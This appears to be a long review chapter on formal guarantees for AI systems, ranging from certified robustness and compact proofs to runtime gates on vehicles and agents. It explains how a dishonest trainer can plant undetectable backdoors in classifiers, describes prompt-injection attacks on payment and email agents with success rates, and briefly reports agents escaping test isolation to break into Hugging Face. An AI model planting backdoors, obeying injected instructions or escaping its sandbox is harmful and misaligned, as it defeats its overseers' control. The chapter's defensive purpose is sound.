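Zhang and colleagues went further than most by certifying the output of a whole pretrained language model. For each of 50 prompts, they tried to prove that the smallest GPT-2 would keep the same most likely next token if the embeddings changed by up to 0.002. They certified 45 prompts when they compared that token only with the 20 most likely tokens for the original prompt, and 20 prompts when they compared it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

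These certificates are not proofs, because they rely on an estimated bound for the error from the deeper layers. Zhang and colleagues measured that error at sample points and doubled the result as a safety margin, but a sample can miss the worst case. An automated attack found no counterexample to any certificate. They also have a slower-growing list of strictly proved results about the first layer. Earlier research identified two first-layer heads in GPT-2 that attend to repeated names. For one head, Zhang and colleagues proved that its main target stayed the same under changes of up to 0.0005 on all 60 prompts. For the other, they could prove this on only one prompt. These are theorems about a real language model, but they don't establish what the model will write.

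### Compact proofs

A *compact proof* is a proof about a network that is shortened by using an explanation from mechanistic interpretability, meaning an account of the algorithm the network has learned. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. The bound has to hold for any weights, so a mistaken explanation can weaken it but can't make it false.

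Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. Each model has about 8,300 parameters, reads four numbers from 0 to 63, and has to output the largest. There are $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The models give far more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to.

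Running a model on every input proves its exact accuracy, on average 99.92 per cent, but takes an estimated 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A shorter proof treats the attention pattern and the copying separately. It shows that if the model is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the others. This proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. A still shorter proof takes about two million operations but relies on more of the explanation of how the model works, and guarantees only 70.2 per cent.

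Proofs about a model's performance become imprecise because of small irregularities in its weights that nobody can explain. These irregularities hardly affect how the model behaves, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In one experiment that simplified four weight matrices one by one, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

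More layers would make this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity across several layers as a combination of learned features. The error $\varepsilon_l$ after layer $l$ obeys a bound of the form

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\delta_l$ is the error it adds. If every layer adds 0.01 and could double earlier errors, the bound after 12 layers is about 41. After 100 layers it exceeds $10^{28}$, even if the real errors mostly cancel out.

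Still, compact proofs have an advantage over the GPT-2 certificates because they cover every possible input instead of a tiny region around one. In later work on networks that learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, a more detailed explanation of the network gave a better bound for the same length of proof. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about the unexplained parts with typical-case ones. That could make the bounds useful, but the result would be an estimate instead of a proof.

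### Randomised smoothing

A developer can avoid analysing the network's internals by running it many times with random noise. Take an image classifier and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the image. The *smoothed* classifier gives whichever answer the original gives most often on these noisy copies. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of that answer and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays the same for every change to the image whose Euclidean length is below

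$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$,

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16.$$

Changing the image by this length moves the cloud of noisy copies by $1.16/0.5 \approx 2.33$ standard deviations, which in the worst case is just enough to reduce the leading answer's share from 99 per cent to 50 per cent.

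Suppose a colour image has 224 by 224 pixels, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to $R = 1.16$ could change one colour value completely, or all 150,528 of them by less than one step each on the usual 0–255 scale. The guarantee holds whatever network is smoothed, which is why smoothing works on networks far too large for other methods.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original, and it shows that the answer is stable but not that it is correct. It is also statistical, because $p_A$ is estimated from a sample. If 10,000 noisy copies of the input all give the same answer, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.9997, which makes $R$ about 1.7. If a million copies all give the same answer, $R$ rises only to about 2.3.

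Smoothing doesn't carry over easily to text, because Gaussian noise can't be added to a word. Adding noise to embeddings gives a radius in embedding space, but the region within that radius may again contain no other prompt. A developer can instead hide words at random. If each word is hidden independently with probability $m$ and an attacker changes $k$ words, all the changes are hidden with probability $m^k$, so the probability of any answer shifts by at most $1 - m^k$. With $m = 0.9$ and $k = 3$, the shift is at most 0.271, so an answer with a probability above 0.771 stays above 0.5.

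This could protect a classifier that decides whether a message is spam, if the classifier still works with nine tenths of the words hidden. At that setting, it can't protect against seven changed words, because the possible shift exceeds one half. An attacker who wants help from a chatbot can write an entirely new prompt. A chatbot also rarely gives the same long reply twice, so there may be no majority answer to certify.

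### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some people argue that verifying an advanced AI is logically impossible, often citing Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes a file. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, checking three cases proves that the dose limiter never outputs more than 10. Programmers can also write software that is easy to verify, for instance by using only loops with a fixed number of repetitions. A language model with limits on its prompts and replies can in principle be checked exhaustively, like any finite machine. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to check $10^{94}$ prompts, which Rice's theorem doesn't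 address.

A newer theorem, which appeared at the FORC 2026 conference on responsible computing, sounds more threatening to trustworthy AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- It is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- A group of people *trust* it if they all assume that it is accurate.
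- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some non-zero chance of solving it too.

The proof adapts the arguments of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Suppose the AI judges whether programs always halt. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program $G$ that takes as input a program $P$ and a record $T$ of the AI judging $P$. If $T$ is a valid record in which the AI concludes that $P$ always halts, $G$ runs $P$ on the pair $(P, T)$ and returns a different answer from $P$'s. Otherwise, $G$ halts immediately.

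If the AI is accurate, $G$ always halts, because it runs only programs that halt. People who trust the AI can prove this in a few lines, but the AI can never reach this conclusion itself. If there were a record $T_G$ of the AI doing so, $G$ would have to return, on the input $(G, T_G)$, an answer different from its own, which is impossible.

The definitions are much stricter than ordinary usage. A system that solved every practical problem but failed on $G$ would not count as having human-level reasoning. The human proof also assumes that the AI is accurate. Developers could add this assumption as an axiom, but the improved system would have its own version of $G$. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is about the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

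The theorem also extends to other properties, including whether a program enters a state defined as harmful. A version for limited computing time matters more in practice because every real computer has a limit. For any number of steps $T$, there is a program with a short proof that it doesn't halt within $T$ steps, yet an accurate system must either run for nearly $T$ steps or decline to answer.

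For a certificate regime, the theorem mainly confirms that a sound verifier must sometimes return "don't know". It is also a reason not to rely on one trusted AI to assess every program, including programs that refer to that AI. The theorem still allows a proof that a particular AI system meets its specification.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Cryptography gives a more practical reason to be pessimistic about inspecting a finished model. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) how a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor in a classifier.

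In one method of planting a backdoor, the trainer adds a component that checks the least significant digits of the input for a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it finds one. Nobody can feasibly produce such a signature without the secret key, so outsiders who can only query the model will not find an input that triggers the backdoor. They might notice the component if they could read the weights.

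The second method hides a backdoor even from inspectors who have the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network that starts from randomly chosen features. The trainer secretly chooses these features from a distribution that only looks random. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from one trained honestly, even though the trainer can change the backdoored network's answer on almost any input by altering that input slightly.

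The theorem also limits verifiers. A sound verifier would never certify the backdoored network as robust, because it isn't. If an efficient sound verifier could certify honest networks of the same type from their weights alone, it could therefore tell the two apart, which is infeasible under the theorem. So for these networks, an outsider can't derive the certificate from the finished model. Giving testers access to the weights, as Seth and Sankarapu propose, would not always be enough.

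As with proof-carrying code, an honest producer can still supply evidence that the inspector cannot get alone. For example, the trainer could take the random features from a public source that nobody controls and let others check that the network used them. Smoothing is another defence. Its guarantee holds even if the original classifier has a backdoor, but only for input changes smaller than the certified radius.

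### What anyone has proved about a frontier model

Some properties of frontier models follow from their architecture. Softmax probabilities add up to 1, and a reply always ends if the software limits its length. Zhang and colleagues prove that after the usual normalisation step, and before the model rescales the result, no number in a list of $d$ numbers can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in absolute value (about 27.7 when $d = 768$). These facts hold for any weights, so proving them does not distinguish a helpful model from a harmful one.

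No one appears to have published a proof of any safety property that depends on what a frontier model has learned. The closest results are for models thousands of times smaller, and they cover attention in one layer, tiny changes to embeddings, or toy tasks such as finding the largest of four numbers.

Researchers could test whether this is likely to change by extending compact proofs to transformers with two, four and eight layers, including the feed-forward parts that Gross and colleagues left out. If the guaranteed accuracy stayed well above chance as layers were added, unexplained noise would be a smaller obstacle than it now seems. Another advance would be a strict proof for GPT-2 that needed no sampling and covered more rewordings of a prompt than a computer could try one by one.

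A convincing verification result for a frontier model would cover every prompt up to a realistic length and account for the arithmetic of the chips that run the model. It might prove that the model never issues a command to delete a patient's records unless the prompt contains a valid authorisation code. An ordinary program that checks the model's commands could enforce that rule much more easily, so proofs about the network itself would be most valuable for behaviour that no such program can recognise.

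## Guarantees that hold whatever model is inside

If engineers can model the physical process an AI system acts on, they can guarantee that the process stays safe without proving anything about the network. They place a gate between the network and the machine, and a verified fallback takes over whenever the gate cannot show that a proposed action is safe. This *model-independent guarantee* holds whatever network produces the actions.

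### Weights, architecture and developer

Suppose a network sets a car's acceleration, and its last layer limits every command to between $-5$ and $2$ m/s². The limit holds whatever the network's weights are, so retraining can't remove it, but the developer could remove it by switching to an architecture without that layer.

A separate program that checks each command is also independent of the architecture. It works equally well whether the commands come from a transformer, a random number generator or a person. The main deployed example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) monitors a human fighter pilot.

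Making the guarantee independent of the developer is harder, because it has to hold even if the people who built the network want it to fail. The network must have no way to alter or bypass the gate, and outsiders must be able to check the gate's proof themselves. If the network and the gate run on the same computer, something like the seL4 kernel has to isolate them from each other.

A safety guarantee still depends on the world model. The limit on acceleration holds on any road, but it doesn't prevent a collision. To prove that the car never hits a wall, someone has to state how quickly its brakes can stop it. Dalrymple and colleagues can leave the choice of AI open only because their world model has to cover every relevant effect of the AI's actions.

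### Why the proof can ignore the network

Let $x_t$ be the state of the process at step $t$, such as the car's position and speed. Let $N(x, u)$ be the set of states that the world model allows one step after action $u$ in state $x$. Engineers need a set $K$ of safe states and a fallback action $b(x)$ that keeps the system inside it:

$$N(x, b(x)) \subseteq K \quad \text{for every } x \in K.$$

The network proposes an action $u_t$. The gate passes it if $N(x_t, u_t) \subseteq K$, and otherwise applies $b(x_t)$. If $x_t$ is in $K$, then $x_{t+1}$ is in $K$ in both cases. By induction, a system that starts in $K$ stays there. The proof holds regardless of how the network chose $u_t$, even if someone trained the network to crash the car.

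$K$ has to leave out states where an accident can no longer be avoided, as well as the accidents themselves. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has some strategy that avoids failure forever, whatever the environment does. The set of all such states is the largest possible $K$. This set is usually too hard to compute for complicated systems, so engineers use a smaller one, and the gate then blocks some actions that would have been safe.

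### A braking gate

A car drives straight towards a wall at speed $v$, with a gap of $d$ metres. If its brakes slow it by $a_b$, it needs $v^2/(2a_b)$ metres to stop, so

$$K = \left\{(d, v) : d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a_b}\right\},$$

and the fallback is to brake fully.

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The gate makes a decision every 0.5 seconds, and the network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². By the next decision the car would travel

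$$20 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 10.25 \text{ metres}$$

and reach 21 m/s, from which it needs $21^2/10 = 44.1$ metres to stop. The gate therefore requires a gap of at least $10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35$ metres. It passes the proposal at 60 metres and refuses it at 52. The refusal is safe, because at 52 metres the car is still in $K$ and full braking would stop it within 40.

On a wet road the same brakes might manage only 2.5 m/s². Stopping from 21 m/s then takes 88.2 metres, and the required gap rises to 98.45 metres. A gate that still assumes a dry road approves the proposal at 60 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s even if it brakes fully from the next decision onwards. The certificate no longer holds, although nobody has changed the network, the gate or the proof. At 60 metres the car was already outside the true safe set, because stopping from 20 m/s on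 the wet road takes 80 metres.

If engineers always assumed wet brakes, the gate would needlessly reject this proposal on dry roads at every gap between 54.35 and 98.45 metres. They could instead fit a water sensor, but the guarantee would then depend on the sensor.

The wall is an easy case because the car never reverses. If the car is short of the wall at the end of a period, it was short of the wall throughout. Other systems can leave the safe region and return between two checks. Hobbs and colleagues note that checking a predicted path at a finite number of points doesn't strictly prove that the whole path is safe.

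### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first proposed it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it runs, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). They must design a new switching rule for each kind of machine.

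Recent work applies the design to learned controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes how to combine it with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda from October, proposes using it for machines controlled partly by large pretrained models. The agenda stresses that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the one it replaces. For example, a car's fallback controller must be able to stop the car, but it doesn't have to be able to drive to a destination.

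Switching to the fallback reduces performance. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design, the fallback keeps control forever once it has taken over. The car whose network proposed accelerating at 52 metres would stop 12 metres short of the wall and stay there. If the gate instead hands control back as soon as a proposal passes, and the network keeps proposing to accelerate, the car brakes for a second, accelerates for half a second and brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues call this repeated switching "chatter". It wears out machinery and annoys passengers.

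Phan and colleagues' system retrains the network after it proposes an unsafe action, and also hands control back to it. They demonstrated this on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on a neural controller for an artificial pancreas. Retraining during use would invalidate any proof about the network's weights, but the proof about the gate still holds.

Sometimes the best available fallback is too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace the advance proof. In one version, the gate passes a proposal only after checking a recovery plan that would keep the system safe from the state the proposal leads to. If the next check fails, the gate carries out the plan it has already checked. In one case study, neural networks steered groups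 of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions within the model of how the aircraft move.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

A network that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a gate, which they call a *shield*, before training starts. They treat safety as a game in which the environment picks any event that the world model allows and the system picks a reply. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state, and $K$ is the set of positions from which it can win whatever the environment does.

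Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate their shield on a tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. After each change, the valve has to stay in its new position for three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield opens the valve until the level reaches 4 litres. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states. Within these limits, the learner is free to find the cheapest way to keep the water hot. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids an action only if some behaviour allowed by the model of the tank could then lead to a violation.

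If the water pressure rises and 3 litres per second flow in, opening the valve at 93 litres can overflow the tank, and the proof does not cover this case. Alshiekh and colleagues set up the game so that the system wins whenever the environment departs from the world model, because the shield only has to work in environments that match it.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that translates a simulated grid world into a formal model with a single command, so the user doesn't have to write or even inspect the model. In one of these worlds the agent may slip into lava, so the shield limits the probability of an accident to a chosen threshold. The translation is possible because the simulator is the agent's entire world. A real water tank has no such program to translate, so somebody has to measure the flows to build the model.

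### Control barrier functions

Instead of switching to a fallback, a gate can make the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. It needs a measure $h(x)$ of how far inside $K$ the system is. For the car,

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a_b},$$

which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. A function like this is a *control barrier function* if, in every safe state, some available action satisfies

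$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it can't shrink at all once it reaches zero. At each moment the gate picks the permitted action closest to the network's proposal. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) contains the proof that a system which starts inside the safe set then remains there.

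In the braking example, a gate of this kind doesn't have to brake at 52 metres. It can reduce the acceleration from 2 to 0.93 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop. A stricter rule might let the margin shrink by at most half in each period, which makes the ride smoother but slower. At 60 metres the margin is 20, and holding speed for one period reduces it to exactly 10. The stricter gate would therefore forbid any acceleration there, whereas the original gate allowed all of the proposed acceleration.

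Engineers have used barrier functions on cars, quadrotors and walking robots, according to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). The method has two known weaknesses. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that when disturbances such as wind push on the system, the proof protects only a relaxed version of the safe set, so engineers have to place the boundary some distance in front of the real hazard. The gate can also trap the system, as the title of *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) indicates. For example, if a robot's goal lies behind a long wall and the network keeps steering straight at it, the gate keeps removing the part of the movement that leads into the wall, and the robot stays safe but stands still and never reaches its goal.

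### Certificates that a network learns

For the car, one line of algebra gives $K$. For more complicated machines, researchers train a neural network to find the certificate and then use a sound verifier to check it. Ammann considers these neural certificates promising for systems like power grids, where a conventional proof may be infeasible.

The standard example is a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns every state a number, rather like energy, that is positive everywhere except at the resting point and always falls as the system moves. A system with such a function settles down, and because the number never rises, the states below any given level form a safe set. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), Abate, Ahmed and colleagues train a network to meet these conditions on sample points. A solver then searches the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, they add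 that point to the samples and retrain the network. If it proves that none exists, the network is a certificate.

Their example system has only two variables, far fewer than a power grid. For a circle of radius 100, the solver found two violations before it accepted the third network. With two neurons, the procedure took 0.06 seconds for a radius of 10 and 48 seconds for a radius of 200, and it ran out of time at 500. With 50 neurons, it succeeded at 500 in 12 seconds, but with two hidden layers it failed at 200 and beyond.

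If the controlled process is random, the certificate can only bound a probability. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a function that is at most 1 where the system starts, at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state, and falls on average at each step until the system reaches its target. The chance that the function ever rises from 1 to $\lambda$ is at most $1/\lambda$, so if $\lambda = 100$, the system has at least a 99 per cent chance of reaching its target without entering an unsafe state.

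The guarantees are weaker in practice. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) had an agent cross a floor of nine rooms while random noise pushed it about. A network trained on the whole route sometimes hit the walls, and they could not verify it. They split the route into short stages, with up to four hours of computation for each. The proved probabilities of completing a single stage safely include 57.7 and 75.1 per cent. These probabilities multiply along the route, so two stages with 72.3 and 61.5 per cent guarantee only 44 per cent together. The agent never touched a wall in the simulated runs they plotted, so the true probability is probably much higher than the proved one.

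Unlike a gate, these certificates also depend on the network being used. The function must fall on average under that particular network's actions, so retraining the network voids the certificate. A learned certificate about the *fallback* avoids this problem because it can define $K$ for a gate, and any network can then make the proposals.

| What changes | Limit in the network's last layer | Learned certificate for one network | Gate with a verified fallback |
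|---|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the network | Holds | Void | Holds |
| The developer replaces the architecture | Void unless the new network has the same layer | Void | Holds |
| The developer is hostile | Holds if outsiders can inspect the deployed network | Holds if outsiders can check it against the deployed network | Holds if the developer cannot alter or bypass the gate |
| The brakes are weaker than modelled | Holds, but never ruled out a collision | Void | Void |

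Learned certificates have had their best results on computer chips, where the design itself supplies an exact model. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues train a network to output a number that never rises while the chip is running, and that falls whenever the chip passes through a certain kind of suspect state. Since the number can't fall forever, the chip can't keep returning to those states, which rules out a violation of the specification. On 194 standard problems, with any time limit under five hours, their prototype completed on average 11 per cent more tasks than the leading commercial tool and 60 per cent more than ABC, an academic one. Engineers could use this method to certify the chip that runs a gate in a car, but the chip's design doesn't model the road, so the certificate wouldn't cover it.

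### A gate on a fighter aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had introduced the system in autumn 2014.

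Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, classify Auto GCAS as a Simplex design. The system continuously predicts the path its one recovery manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital terrain map. It takes over when that path is about to enter a safety buffer around the terrain. Pilots learn the same manoeuvre in training, which helped them trust the system.

The incident is evidence that a gate can save a life when the primary controller has failed completely, but one rescue is weak evidence of how often the system would fail. Auto GCAS also has deliberate gaps in its protection. Its requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. It doesn't act if the aircraft is landing, refuelling in the air or flying too slowly, or if a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

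The designers ranked the requirements this way because pilots would not tolerate a system that intervened too readily. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the pilots' choices that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. At 400 knots, that is about 300 metres of flight.

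One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Suppose a very cautious gate prevents every crash when it is on, but pilots fly without it a fifth of the time. If the danger is spread evenly, it prevents 80 per cent of crashes. A gate that misses one crash in 20 but is always left on prevents 95 per cent, even though its proof is weaker.

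### Where the guarantee breaks

The braking gate checks only acceleration in a straight line. If the network also steers, it can swerve into a lane where a lorry is 10 metres ahead, and the proof doesn't cover steering. For the guarantee to hold, every channel through which the network can affect the process has to pass through the gate, including messages that might persuade a driver to turn the gate off.

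The gate also relies on its sensors. Engineers can allow for sensor errors of a known size. If the measured gap may be up to 3 metres too long and the measured speed up to 0.5 m/s too low, the gate has to measure a gap of at least 59.73 metres, instead of 54.35, before it passes the proposal to accelerate. But if a camera and a second neural network measure the gap, nobody may know how large the error can be. That network might fail to detect a white lorry. The guarantee then still depends on the perception network, even though it is independent of the driving network, and *Science of Safe AI* lists this entanglement of perception and control among the open problems. A wrong reading can also make the fallback dangerous. With a faulty navigation unit, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system checks its own inputs and doesn't intervene if they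 fail.

Some processes have no safe fallback. A car can stop, but an aeroplane can't, so its fallback might be to circle at a safe height until the fuel runs low. An infusion pump that delivers a painkiller can fall back to delivering nothing, but stopping a drug that keeps up the patient's blood pressure may be as deadly as an overdose. A gate for a pump delivering that drug would need a verified controller that can keep the patient stable on its own, and for some patients no one may know how to build one.

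Certificates that are valid for each system alone can fail when the systems interact. Suppose two cars approach each other head-on at 20 m/s, 60 metres apart, and each gate treats the other car as a wall. Both gates let their cars accelerate, because each car needs only 54.35 metres to accelerate for half a second and then stop. After that half second the cars are 39.5 metres apart, and together they need 88.2 metres to stop. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a better rule for autonomous vehicles. The gate computes the set of positions that each vehicle, including its own, could soon reach, and takes over if its own vehicle's set overlaps with another's. This requires a model of what other drivers might do. If the model allows them to do anything, the gate will hardly let a car move in dense traffic.

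Hobbs and colleagues therefore see these gates as a way to increase confidence in a system, but they still want some evidence that the primary controller is safe.

### Testing gates in richer settings

Researchers could test model independence by training a network to cause collisions and putting it behind the gate of a real vehicle. On a test track, they could add rain, pedestrian dummies, camera-based perception and other manufacturers' vehicles with their own gates. As long as every observation fits the world model, the network should never cause a collision. If it does, the proof, the gate or the checker contains an error. Collisions when observations don't fit the world model would show the engineers which assumption to widen.

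A gate that keeps the vehicle parked would also pass this test, so the researchers would have to publish how many of an ordinary network's proposals the gate refused, how much longer each journey took, and how often operators switched the gate off. They would also have to report how much of the time the world behaved as the model allows. Ammann's programme aims to build monitors that check this during operation, though *Science of Safe AI* cautions that monitors often have no true answer to compare their readings with. On a test track, surveying instruments could supply the true positions, so the researchers could count the departures from the model that the vehicle's own monitor missed.

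## Language-model agents with checked actions and outputs

A gate on a bank account needs little more than a clock and a record of past payments, unlike a braking gate, which needs a model of tyres and roads. Suppose a company lets a language model read its invoices and pay them. A system like this, which acts by sending commands to other software, is an *agent*, and each command is a *tool call*. The company's one rule is that the agent may pay at most £1,000 in any 24 hours, and only to payees on a list.

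### A gate for payments

The model doesn't have the bank password. It can only ask the gate, a small program outside the model, to pay an amount $a$ to a payee $p$. The gate adds up everything it has paid in the previous 24 hours, which comes to $S$, and makes the payment only if

$$p \text{ is on the list}, \qquad a > 0, \qquad S + a \le 1{,}000.$$

It records each payment before it considers another request.

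The limit holds over any 24-hour period. When the gate made the last payment in the period, $S$ included all the earlier ones, because they fell within the preceding 24 hours. The gate made that last payment only because $S + a$ was at most 1,000, so the total for the period can't be higher. This is the same invariance argument as for the braking gate, with refusal as the fallback, so the limit holds whatever model makes the requests.

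Small changes to the rule would break it. If the gate accepted negative amounts, a "payment" of −£500 would lower $S$ and make room for another £500. *Soteria* (2026) describes a framework for checking agents' plans and actions, in which each tool has a contract to prevent such errors. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number. If the gate counted spending from midnight, as the data-centre gateway did, the agent could pay £1,000 just before midnight and another £1,000 just after. The agent must also have no way to edit the list of payees.

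Suppose a listed supplier sends a £1,000 invoice for work it never did. The agent pays it without breaking any rule, and the company loses £1,000. If this happens every day for a month, the company loses £30,000. The gate limits how fast the company can lose money, but it doesn't check whether the company owes the money. The company could require a matching delivery record for each payment, but then a false delivery record would let the payment through.

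Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a gate on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Without the gate, 46.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. With the gate, no money reached the attacker's account in 288 attempts, but in eight of them the agent followed the attacker's request to pay someone the user had paid before, which the policy allows.

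### Rules that depend on what came before

Most agents have more tools than this one, and whether a tool call is safe often depends on earlier events. For example, an email to an outsider is harmless if it summarises a public document, but not if it contains a secret because the agent followed instructions in an attacker's document.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a monitor that keeps a graph of which messages, files and tool results may have influenced each action. People write the policy in Datalog, a simple logic language for querying databases. One rule blocks an action if it meets three conditions:

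- It sends something to an outside recipient.
- Untrusted material may have influenced it.
- Sensitive material may have influenced it.

Influence passes along the graph, so if a message may depend on an untrusted file, everything that depends on the message also counts as untrusted. FORGE treats a model's reply as depending on everything earlier in the conversation. This is safe but sometimes too strict. If the agent has read a secret file, the monitor may block a later email that contains nothing secret.

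If the policy denies an action, the action never runs. As with the braking gate, this holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and the monitor's facts are accurate. A guarantee covers only the channels its designers modelled. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face from tests in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. The benchmark counts some blocked attempts as successes, and without those the rate was 0.2 per cent. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE did not check in this test. With FORGE, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent.

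FORGE did better on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service under a written company policy. The average success rate of three leading models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks. An agent that breaks an airline's policy has usually failed its task anyway, and FORGE tells the agent why it blocked a call, so the agent can try something else. Other systems add rules about the order of calls, which could require an agent to verify a customer's identity before opening their records. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that checks such rules while the model is still generating the call.

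### CaMeL and the origin of data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, checks the agent's tool calls and also changes how the agent works. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The other extracts values from untrusted material, such as emails, but can't call tools or send instructions to the first model.

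An ordinary program then runs the plan. It labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the plan is to read the invoice, extract the account number and amount, and pay. An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step that emails the company's bank statements to a stranger, because the plan was written before the invoice was read. The instruction can still change the account number, but the label shows that the number came from the invoice, so a policy can block the payment.

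Like the payment gate, CaMeL treats the model as a black box, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. But CaMeL came without a proof that its tracking catches every flow of data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) supply such a proof for a small programming language of their own. They proved in Lean that changing a program's untrusted data can't change the probabilities of its trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. It applies directly to the software that calls the model, so there is no separate implementation that might differ from the verified one.

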